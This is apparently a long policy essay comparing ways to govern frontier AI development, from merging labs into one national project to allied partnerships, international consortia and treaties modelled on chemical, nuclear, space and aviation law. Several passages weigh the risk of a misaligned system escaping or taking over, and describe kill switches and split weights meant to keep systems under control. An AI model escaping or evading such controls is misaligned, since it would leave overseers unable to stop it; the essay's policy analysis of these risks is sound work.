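A government could require the same security from every lab, and help them pay for it, without merging them. A single project would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If its staff and buildings were numerous enough, it could also be easier to penetrate than several small projects. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, though they say they aren't security experts.

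### Power, and the chance of an AI takeover

Centralizing development in one project would clearly concentrate power. There would be no rival lab with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. Without competitors, the project wouldn't have to sell its best systems, so everyone else would probably have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. All of this would make it easier to stage a coup by the routes that Davidson and Hadshar later described.

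Careful design could reduce the danger. For example, the project could do only pretraining and safety tests, then let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a lab in a competitive market has to sell access to survive, whereas a monopoly does so only while the policy lasts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends an internal audit body, a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but doesn't manage the risks itself, and plans for stolen weights and internal power grabs. These measures would help against carelessness but would be much weaker against a project director who was planning a power grab, unless the auditors could also report to someone outside the project.

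They think it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. But their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would greatly concentrate power without doing much to prevent an AI takeover.

The strongest objection is that they give too little weight to AI takeover. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people who work on the problem, and say they haven't modelled how that risk trades off against concentrated power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that centralizing cut the chance of takeover by a quarter, added five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. If the chance of takeover were 8%, centralizing would remove two points of risk and add five. If it were 40%, centralizing would remove ten and add five, so it would reduce the overall risk.

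A high estimate of the danger from misaligned AI would reverse Hadshar and Davidson's verdict against centralizing only if centralizing also reduced that danger. They think it would do so only slightly, since China would race harder. But fewer projects might be safer even if nobody raced, because each project that builds a superintelligent system might build one that escapes. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of this, the chance of at least one escape would be about 23%. Real labs use similar methods and would often make the same mistake, so a merger would help less than this suggests. Still, someone who thinks alignment is very hard has good reason to reject the verdict.

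Some people consider the question pointless because they expect rising costs to leave only one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second project can pay for itself if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, even when the two split the revenue. They would also limit the leader's advantage, perhaps by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. That would keep competitors close behind, but it would also put powerful weights in more places where they could be stolen.

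### Private companies with shareholders everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) focuses on who owns the developers and takes no position on how many there should be. One or more private companies would build AGI, investors and governments around the world could buy their shares, and the host country, probably the United States, would make the rules. In his example, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others 1,000. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but those with more votes might be restricted to founders and to citizens of countries that accepted a common safety framework.

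The company would train the models, hold the weights and choose its products. The host government could monitor it, block a product or halt development, but would promise not to seize the company or tax it punitively. Foreign governments could vote their shares and regulate AI in their own markets. They might also hold cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending approval. Bostrom hopes that rival countries that owned part of American AI would feel less need to race against it or sabotage it, though he expects some to keep their own projects.

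Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would score about 0.96, because nearly 96% of humanity would own none of it. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is a small improvement, and most people would own almost nothing either way. Fund managers also vote on behalf of many investors, and three of them control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500.

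In mid-2025 Bostrom thought the industry already roughly resembled his model. Anthropic's stock-market listing brought the industry closer to it, although the company's founders can outvote everyone who bought shares. American politics has been less encouraging for the model. Officials tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business, and Sanders's 50% tax looks like the kind Bostrom wants governments to renounce. A president's promise not to seize a lab would also be hardest to believe once the lab was powerful enough to be worth seizing.

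### An allied partnership that gets the best chips

Belfield proposes a single partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and a private contractor led the work. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending. He thinks the F-35 is a better comparison than CERN, which could admit rival states because particle physics has little military use.

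The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow through its access to hardware. Chipmakers would sell it their most advanced chips first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership for a set period. Once it had moved on to the next generation, licensed companies could get the older chips. Private labs could join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield stresses that nobody would ban them from frontier training, but being unable to buy the chips might have much the same effect as a ban.

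The US government would make the main decisions after consulting its allies, and its security agencies would guard the data centres, which would be in the United States. The allies would have no vote, but they could leave, and some control essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced chips.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security, behind a purely national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and the one on misuse seems generous for a partnership in which allies can only object or leave. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States then denied them access to the bomb. Modern allies would have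 more leverage if they could withhold the next generation of chips, but they would have to agree among themselves to do so.

Belfield also expected rising costs to lead companies and governments to form partnerships, because a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company". Anthropic has since reportedly made compute commitments on that scale alone, so sharing costs looks like a weaker reason for a partnership than it did in 2024.

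### An international project on the Intelsat model

Dario Amodei, who fears that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company, wants elected governments to have more than a consultative role. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he agrees with people who ask why governments aren't building this technology and suggests "some kind of joint governance". But he didn't name the powers these governments would have, and Anthropic gives up little by making the offer while no joint body exists to accept it.

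The philosopher William MacAskill describes an international consortium in detail, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, published in January 2026. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban other training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them. China could join, but not as a founder. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the limit would get a share of the profits, while those that broke it would lose all trade in AI.

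The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would just reach two-thirds of the votes if all eight other founders, who would have 15% between them, supported it. Any four founders could block a major decision. MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include starting or stopping a training run, so the United States could apparently decide that alone, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

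The other founders would have two physical safeguards. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so in theory no country could use them alone. But running the model would still require working weights, so dividing them would protect stored copies better than those in use. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, and half of those data centres would be outside the United States. MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept this, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

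Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why sharing control might matter so much. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. A private company is less likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. But if a company did, its chief executive or largest shareholders would hold power over everyone. If several governments ran the project together, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian. Forethought presents this as one consideration among many, and it is much weaker if AI advances slowly enough for competitors to keep up.

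MacAskill uses Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as his precedent. It began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States about 61% of the votes through a private company, Comsat. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance.

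Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes let its share of control shrink over time. But it is weaker evidence that the country would do so with AGI, because nobody could copy a satellite by stealing a file or use one to overpower other governments. Bostrom adds that Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a rival network. Unlike a second satellite network, which can coexist safely with the first, a second AGI project could restart the race.

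MacAskill tentatively favours an international project but has become less sure since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make companies solve alignment. He also worries that an international project would make decisions slowly and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

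### Comparing the designs

| Design | Racing | Concentration of power | Security of weights | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated private labs | Continues, but a regulator can slow all domestic labs together | Lowest, if no lab gets far ahead | A thief needs only the weakest lab; the state can impose standards | Closest to the present; needs a binding law |
| One American project (Aschenbrenner) | Ends at home; may get worse with China | Highest, with one project close to one president | Best defences, but the most determined attackers | Needs money, new powers and willing staff |
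| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Rivals have a stake in American success; labs still race if there are several | Split between company and host government; founders may keep control | Much as for private labs; data centres abroad add exposure | Easy to begin; promises not to seize companies are hard to trust |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Ends among Western labs if the partnership gets all the best chips | High; allies can object or leave | Strong, though allied staff add some risk | Needs chipmakers to cooperate and allies to accept American control |
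| International project (MacAskill) | Ends among members; outsiders may continue | Shared, with an American majority and vetoes on major decisions | Divided weights, but more countries to secure | Lowest; needs a treaty and a ban on rival projects |

The designs that would reduce racing most are also hard to undo. A government that starts with several labs can merge them later, but it would struggle to recreate independent competitors after a merger. This is a reason to delay merging them, although a government that waited too long might have to improvise a merger in a crisis.

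Hadshar and Davidson mention a simpler arrangement, in which several labs remain but each needs a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This would centralise part of the authority to stop development without centralising training, so rival labs could still check one another's claims. If the danger grew, the body could approve fewer projects, or only one. It would need protection from the labs' lobbying and from a president who wanted to favour one of them. Its refusals would bind only labs in countries that recognised its authority, so slowing Chinese labs too would take an agreement with Beijing and a way to verify that both sides complied.

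## Do international AI treaties move control from firms to states?

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would bind both governments, and each would then have to make its own labs comply. Most proposed treaties would strengthen states at the labs' expense by giving governments more access to the labs and some authority to stop them. But few would require a government to own a lab, and some would also take powers away from governments.

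### From a treaty to a lab

If the president signed a treaty forbidding training runs above 10^27 computing operations without a regulator's approval, and two-thirds of the Senate consented, OpenAI and Anthropic would still hold all six powers of custody. Congress would probably have to act too, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that American courts can't enforce a treaty unless its terms take effect directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out.

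The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Article VII requires each state to pass laws prohibiting people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, with criminal penalties for violations. Under an equivalent AI law, a lab would need permission to start the largest training runs, and the authority to refuse or halt those runs would pass to a national regulator.

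The regulator would then need information from labs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state sets up a National Authority, which collects data from companies and passes it on. Britain must declare the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end, and its plans for the most dangerous chemicals at least 90 days before the next year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. India's bill to implement the convention, published by Indian Kanoon, proposed requiring everyone engaged in relevant activities to register. An AI regulator would need much faster reports, because labs release new models every few months. Whatever the reporting schedule, the regulator would no longer need a lab's consent to inspect it.

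Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW receives states' declarations and may send inspectors to check them, but it doesn't give orders to companies. Article VIII requires it to work in the least intrusive way that will do the job and to ask only for information it needs. An AI body with the same mandate would share the power to inspect with states but have no power to stop anything.

Finally, a company that breaks the rules faces its own country's courts, while its government answers to other governments for failing to enforce them. The OPCW's Executive Council can ask a state to correct a violation by a set date and, in grave cases, take the matter to the UN Security Council. Under a similar AI treaty, the United States and China, which have the leading labs, could veto any Security Council penalty against themselves.

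After this process, the lab would still own its weights, employ its researchers and train smaller models as it liked. It would also decide what to release and for which uses, unless the treaty covered those decisions too.

### Chemicals, space, nuclear power and aviation

Private companies still make most of the world's chemicals. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each state the right to produce and use even toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, subject to checks that depend on how dangerous the chemicals are. The checks are strictest for nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and lightest for ordinary chemical plants, such as those that produce more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals.

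*The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (Diplomat Magazine, 2015) reports that inspectors had completed 3,000 visits to industry by August 2015, that they were making 241 a year, and that more than 80 countries had plants open to inspection. The OPCW later cut the planned number to 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. By the end of August 2025 it had also carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons themselves, according to a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute (2026).

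The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators, helped to test inspection methods and lobbied the Senate, which approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. The companies had a commercial reason: the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600m a year in exports. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the treaty also protected companies by requiring the government to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to admit inspectors.

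The labs have less reason to help with a treaty than chemical companies did. Chemical companies gave up a product that hardly any of them sold, in return for keeping their markets. A treaty that limited frontier training would restrict the labs' main product. They might still support one that bound every competitor, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they want, but it is much less clear that a treaty would serve their interests.

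Space law relies on states to supervise companies and has no international inspectorate. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise those companies. In 2018, for example, the American start-up Swarm launched four tiny satellites from India after the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it feared they would be too small to track. The commission fined Swarm $900,000. Swarm continued to own and operate satellites, but the US government decided whether to grant them American radio licences.

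Article VII also makes a state liable for damage that a launched object does to other countries if the state arranged the launch or the launch took place from its territory. This gives the state its own reason to be careful. The United States makes launch companies insure against third-party claims, up to $500m, and may pay part of any excess. A similar AI rule would make the American government liable if an OpenAI agent broke into a foreign company's systems. That would raise the government's *k* in the earlier inequality, the share of the harm it expects to bear, and so encourage it to supervise the lab. But someone would first have to trace the agent, which is harder than identifying a fallen satellite.

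Nuclear safeguards put international inspectors inside private plants. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 verification visits and checks at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days at such sites in 2023, according to NEI Magazine.

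TEPCO owned and ran Fukushima Daiichi under this system, but the inspectors only accounted for nuclear material and had no power to make the company build a higher sea wall. Similarly, an AI inspectorate that only measured computing power could confirm that a lab had stayed below an agreed threshold, but not whether the resulting model was safe.

Airlines, too, can remain private. The Chicago Convention of 1944 lets the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopt safety standards under Article 37, and Article 38 requires a state to report where its own rules differ. Under Article 33, states must recognise one another's aircraft and crew certificates if they meet the minimum standards. ICAO audits governments, not airlines, and leaves punishment to other governments. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's oversight fell short and barred Mexican airlines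 from starting new routes to the United States for more than two years.

The weakness of this arrangement is that foreign governments rely heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's country. Many accepted American certification of the 737 MAX with limited checks of their own, and the American regulator had relied on Boeing's employees.

### Certifying countries instead of labs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies the aviation model to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while national regulators would oversee the labs. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

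In one version, each regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A lab would need one to develop and deploy a model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations. The lab itself would need a second, based on its security and compliance record. A data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed labs or projects. The 10^24 threshold now looks very low, since it is a hundredth of the one in President Biden's reporting rules, but the authors expected governments to adjust it.

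Member states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but these restrictions would apply automatically, and a government would have to act to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims but that those with trade provisions did better.

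The threat is much more convincing against a small country than against the United States. If the organisation withdrew America's certificate, the other members would have to give up American models that their hospitals, banks and software companies already use, so those members would be tempted to certify the country whatever its regulator did. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that the stronger version of the agreement could unravel if a few large markets left.

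Foreign inspectors would not normally enter an American lab under this plan. Trager and colleagues want to prevent states from using inspections to steal a rival's technology, and think leading countries can design their own agencies to limit the risk. China would therefore have to trust an American agency's account of American labs. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies for them, which would save money and might be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, made the same point about lifts, saying that people have more confidence in an outside inspector than in a notice from the building's owner.

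This design would move a good deal of authority from labs to national governments. A regulator could refuse a licence, set security requirements and control access to a model after release. The international organisation could take away a country's certificate, but this would penalise the government directly and the lab only indirectly.

### An inspectorate, a chip treaty and a cap

Belfield would give an international agency a larger role. It would begin with the network of government AI safety institutes, which would agree on tests and safeguards at summits. The agency would then monitor whether countries applied the safeguards and eventually try out its own audits of data centres. National regulators would still approve training runs and halt those that broke the rules.

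Some of the checking could be automated. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects the lab's secrets, but the auditor would need another way to tell a forbidden training run from legitimate work.

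The labs might accept international inspectors more readily than other kinds of control. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international mechanism like the IAEA that could include China. This would constrain OpenAI little if the inspectors only reported what they found, but much more if the other members expected the US government to stop a training run whenever the inspectors objected.

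Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if they had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, random audits would check that it was where its owner claimed, and later chips might have built-in security features. One clear advantage over nuclear controls is that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield.

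A chip treaty would mostly restrict labs in countries outside it and the companies that sell them chips. For a lab in California, the main change would be the licensing system that its own government had to maintain. Countries that need to import chips would also want something in return, as non-nuclear states did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV of that treaty promises them peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, which they have not achieved. Belfield's agency would have to both police AI and spread its benefits. The plan also assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge numbers of advanced chips.

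A cap on training would work differently, because it would take the power to train above a certain size away from the labs without giving it to anyone else. The obvious precedent is Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which commits each state "never under any circumstances" to develop or possess chemical weapons or help anyone else to do so. But the effect of a cap would depend heavily on its wording. If a treaty barred only companies from training above 10^27 operations, government projects would be the only ones left at the frontier, and the treaty might be the quickest route to hard nationalization. If it barred everyone, governments would gain the authority to police the cap but lose the option of building such a system themselves.

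The table compares these designs with the joint international project that William MacAskill proposes, in which member states would ban any other large training run the project had not approved.

| Design | What labs lose | What national governments gain | What an international body gains | Can labs stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | Freedom to train or release large models without a licence | Inspection, licensing and stop authority | Audits of governments; inspection of labs where a state asks | Yes |
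| IAEA-type inspectorate (Belfield) | Control over who sees inside their data centres | Inspection and stop authority | Inspection, but no power to halt a run | Yes |
| Chip treaty (Belfield) | Access to advanced chips, if their country is uncertified | Control over chip exports | Certification and possibly a chip registry | Yes |
| Cap binding everyone | Training above the cap | Stop authority, but no right to exceed the cap themselves | Verification | Yes, below the cap |
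| Joint project (MacAskill) | Independent training at the frontier, with the release decisions that go with it | Votes and shared safeguards | Training, weights, release and stop authority | Yes, including as contractors |

Only the joint project would move most of the six powers at the frontier away from firms, and even it could hire a private lab to do the work. The other designs would move inspection and some authority to stop work, mostly to national governments. In a country that already had a strict licensing law, the treaty might transfer almost nothing.

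A treaty could protect a lab from its own government. The United States took Claude Fable 5 offline without publishing a threshold, and according to The Cairo Review, soft nationalization is already under way without a treaty. A law carrying out a treaty would at least have to define what it prohibited, and it could include a warrant requirement like the one for chemical plants. But officials might also keep their export control and procurement powers, so the lab would benefit only if Congress made the new law replace some of their existing discretion.

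### Whether inspection powers grow

Libertarians can object that an inspectorate with modest powers will gain more, and nuclear safeguards provide some evidence for this. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking the country's declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors visit more kinds of places and take environmental samples. More than 140 states now apply it.

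The IAEA can also put pressure on countries that keep older terms. States with very little nuclear material could once sign an agreement that exempted them from most checks. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 to replace that agreement, and the agency now says it can no longer conclude whether states that kept the original are complying. These states have broken no rule, but their neighbours no longer get the agency's assurance about them.

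These powers grew because states accepted them, and states can stop cooperating. The IAEA (2025) told Iran that nothing could justify suspending its safeguards agreement, but in February 2026 the agency stopped all its fieldwork there because of the war. The IAEA (2026) reported that by June it had inspected only one nuclear power plant in the country since the halt. The number of planned chemical industry inspections has fallen since 2015. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no state is known to have used this right.

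The growth of national powers may be a bigger danger. American prosecutors once used the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty against a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover such a case. An official could similarly use a broadly worded AI law against a harmless company, perhaps one that had criticised the government.

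Inspections could also spread for a technical reason, because a given AI model takes fewer chips to train as methods improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and that better methods halve that number every year. After seven years it would take about 780 chips, which is below the 1,000-chip threshold at which Trager and colleagues would start licensing data centres. A treaty that still aimed to prevent that model would have to cover university clusters and small companies, and eventually perhaps private homes. A limited regime could in this way turn into the surveillance that libertarians fear. Requiring a new vote by national legislatures whenever the threshold fell would make the expansion slower and more visible, but would not remove the technical reason for it.

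### Whether states regain power only on paper

Sceptics of corporate power worry that governments would sign treaties while the labs went on making the decisions. Chesterman calls international AI rules "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries, all rich, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, and that about a hundred had joined none. He also observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

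Even a binding treaty can impose few obligations on companies. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must address the risks from private companies, but they can choose between applying the convention's main obligations to those companies and taking other measures. A state could therefore ratify the convention and barely limit a lab's power to train and release models.

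Even a treaty with real inspections could leave regulators dependent on the labs' engineers, as the Federal Aviation Administration was on Boeing's. How much this matters depends on what the treaty requires regulators to judge. Officials can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without understanding much about the model, but they would need far more expertise to assess a lab's safety case. Governments are therefore more likely to gain real control from a cap on training than from a duty to make models safe. But a cap would restrict large models whether or not they were dangerous, and it would miss dangerous small ones.

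### Treaties that bind the state's own use

Most AI laws do not cover much of governments' own use of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the EU AI Act's exclusion of systems for purely military, defence or national-security purposes the clearest example of a common exemption. Separate rules apply to those systems but are often unpublished, so when no rule is public, outsiders can't tell whether a secret one exists.

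Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI. They expect military arms control to be slower and harder, and hope civilian rules would provide practice for it. This is a reasonable way to start an agreement, but on its own it would strengthen the state considerably, because it would exempt the government's own programme. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention similarly exempts military, customs and police aircraft.

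The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can accept limits on themselves. Its members had to declare their weapons and destroy them under international inspection within ten years of the treaty taking effect. India gave the ban in Article I the force of national law, according to its National Authority's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*. Kiribati's implementing law has a section headed "Act binds the Republic", according to the text published by PacLII (2006), a legal database for the Pacific islands. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline.

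American law still lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A president hiding an AI programme would have a strong reason to use such a clause, so any exemption like this would need a substitute check, perhaps by a court or a congressional committee with security clearances.

Some states cheat on the treaties they join. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and over the next 11 years inspectors found gaps and contradictions in its declaration, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). After the Assad government fell, the OPCW (2025) said it had no doubt that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead it about the size of their programme. The inspectors could tell that something was wrong, but they couldn't establish the full truth while that government stayed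 in power.

A treaty without inspectors can have worse results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from making biological weapons but created no body to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then expanded the secret programme behind the Sverdlovsk leak and the Stepnogorsk plant. An AI treaty that relied on armed forces to comply without inspection would invite similar violations, particularly if each side suspected the other of cheating.

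A cap on training would be easier to apply to armed forces than a rule about how they use AI. Inspectors could confirm that a military data centre had too few chips for a forbidden run without learning what the chips were used for. This check wouldn't reveal whether a government was using an existing model to spy on its citizens. But a government bound by the same cap as its labs would have less to gain by taking one over.

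## How trust in states or firms shapes verdicts on international regimes

Two people can agree on what a treaty would do and still disagree about whether to sign it, because one worries more about the labs and the other about the governments that would control them. People who think the labs are reckless but trust governments will usually want a strong international regime, while people who trust the labs and fear governments will usually oppose one.

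Governments also disagree about international oversight of AI. An article in China Daily, a state newspaper, presents AI as a global public good that needs coordination. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, China endorsed multilateral oversight, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

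Some people trust neither states nor companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and companies, and calls for institutions that let all four check one another. The framework assumes a liberal democracy, so it is harder to apply to a treaty that includes China.

A person who trusts neither a lab nor its regulator might still accept a rule requiring both to approve a release, because either could block it. Suppose each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve it only 9% of the time. But a regulator that relies on the lab's test results will often repeat the lab's mistakes.

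The table gives the verdict that each combination tends towards, with an example of someone who roughly fits it.

| | Trusts firms | Distrusts firms |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts states | Supports a partnership between governments and labs, with inspection. Example: Belfield, judging by his proposals | Supports strong powers for governments, including through a treaty. Example: the Chinese government, in its public statements. Exception: people who expect the labs to capture the treaty |
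| Distrusts states | Opposes a treaty. Example: Peter Thiel, who fears world government. Exception: people who want a treaty to restrain governments | Supports only a regime in which several bodies can block one another. Examples: Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues; Vitalik Buterin |

The examples are imperfect. Thiel funds AI, but this doesn't prove he trusts the labs with catastrophic risk. China can endorse multilateral oversight without intending to admit inspectors. Kratsios is hard to place because he speaks for one government while opposing global control.

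The exceptions reverse the usual verdict. For example, a critic of the labs may oppose a treaty because the labs would help write it. TechRound reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 89% of people wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, but 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. The poll concerned British rules, and labs might find a treaty easier to influence, because few voters follow negotiations, or harder, because they would have to persuade many governments.

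Critics of states may want a treaty because they see governments as the danger. Campaigners against autonomous weapons are the clearest example. Chesterman traces their efforts to about 2009, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control began work. In 2013, a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on such weapons. Many AI rules exempt armed forces, and these campaigners would gain little from a treaty that did the same.

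### A threshold for supporting a regime

Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe if AI development continues without an international regime, and *r* the share of that risk the regime would remove. Let *a* be the extra chance of an equally bad outcome because a state abuses the powers the regime gives it. The regime is worth having if

**a < r · q**

Distrust of firms mostly raises *q*, and distrust of states mostly raises *a*. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

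Suppose a supporter of a treaty puts the risk from AI development without the regime (*q*) at 10% and the risk the regime would add (*a*) at 2%, and thinks the regime would halve the first risk (*r* = 0.5). By these estimates, the regime would remove five percentage points of risk and add two. A sceptic agrees about *r* but puts *q* at 3% and *a* at 4%. By the sceptic's estimates, the regime would remove 1.5 points and add four, making the world more dangerous.

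Suppose negotiators limit the regime to counting chips in large data centres. This removes less risk, so *r* falls to 0.3, but both people agree that it adds only one point. The supporter still favours the regime, because it removes three points and adds one. The sceptic still opposes it, but only narrowly, because it removes 0.9 points and adds one. The sceptic would support this narrow regime if *q* were above about 3.3%, compared with 8% for the broad one.

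A narrower design can therefore bring the two sides much closer without changing what either thinks of governments or labs. For the supporter, though, the net benefit falls from three points to two. The sceptic also has to believe the regime will stay narrow, which is hard for someone who expects inspection powers to grow.

The inequality also explains the exceptions in the table. A critic of the labs who expects them to weaken the treaty might put *r* at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Even with *q* at 10%, the regime would remove only one point of risk, less than the two it adds. A critic of states who expects the treaty to restrain governments would put *a* below zero, because the treaty would make state abuse less likely. That person should support it even if *q* is close to zero.

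### Trust in which government?

People often trust their own government with AI much more than they trust a rival's. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, with shares ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India (*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The medians were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April, and 8,628 Americans in two separate polls that spring, according to IT-Online.

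Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 47% did not, while 43% trusted the EU and 13% trusted China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with technology companies and the EU in between.

This is awkward for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because each public would have to rely on the government it trusts least. Distrust of a rival lowers *r*. If the regime in the earlier example would achieve nothing unless China complied, the supporter would have to put the chance of compliance above 40%. Foreign inspectors could raise that estimate.

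Trust in one's own government also depends on who runs it. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, that share had risen to 74%, while among Republicans it had fallen from 70% to 61%. A treaty would probably outlast several presidents, so voters should also consider how a government they voted against might use it. A voter who puts *a* at 1% under one party and 5% under the other, and expects each to govern half the time, should use the average, 3%.

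This distrust may extend to international bodies. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* found that trust in the United Nations fell between 2024 and 2025, along with trust in national governments and companies. But people may distrust the UN and still support international cooperation in principle. Gallup found in 2025 that most Americans favoured multilateral cooperation in developing AI.

Americans' support weakens when cooperation would reduce their country's control. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, a spring 2026 poll, 83% of Americans supported slowing AGI development until people understood the risks better. When Fathom made them choose, only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI, while 41% wanted the United States to keep full control of its own course. Republicans were the only group to prefer national control.

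### Competence and motives

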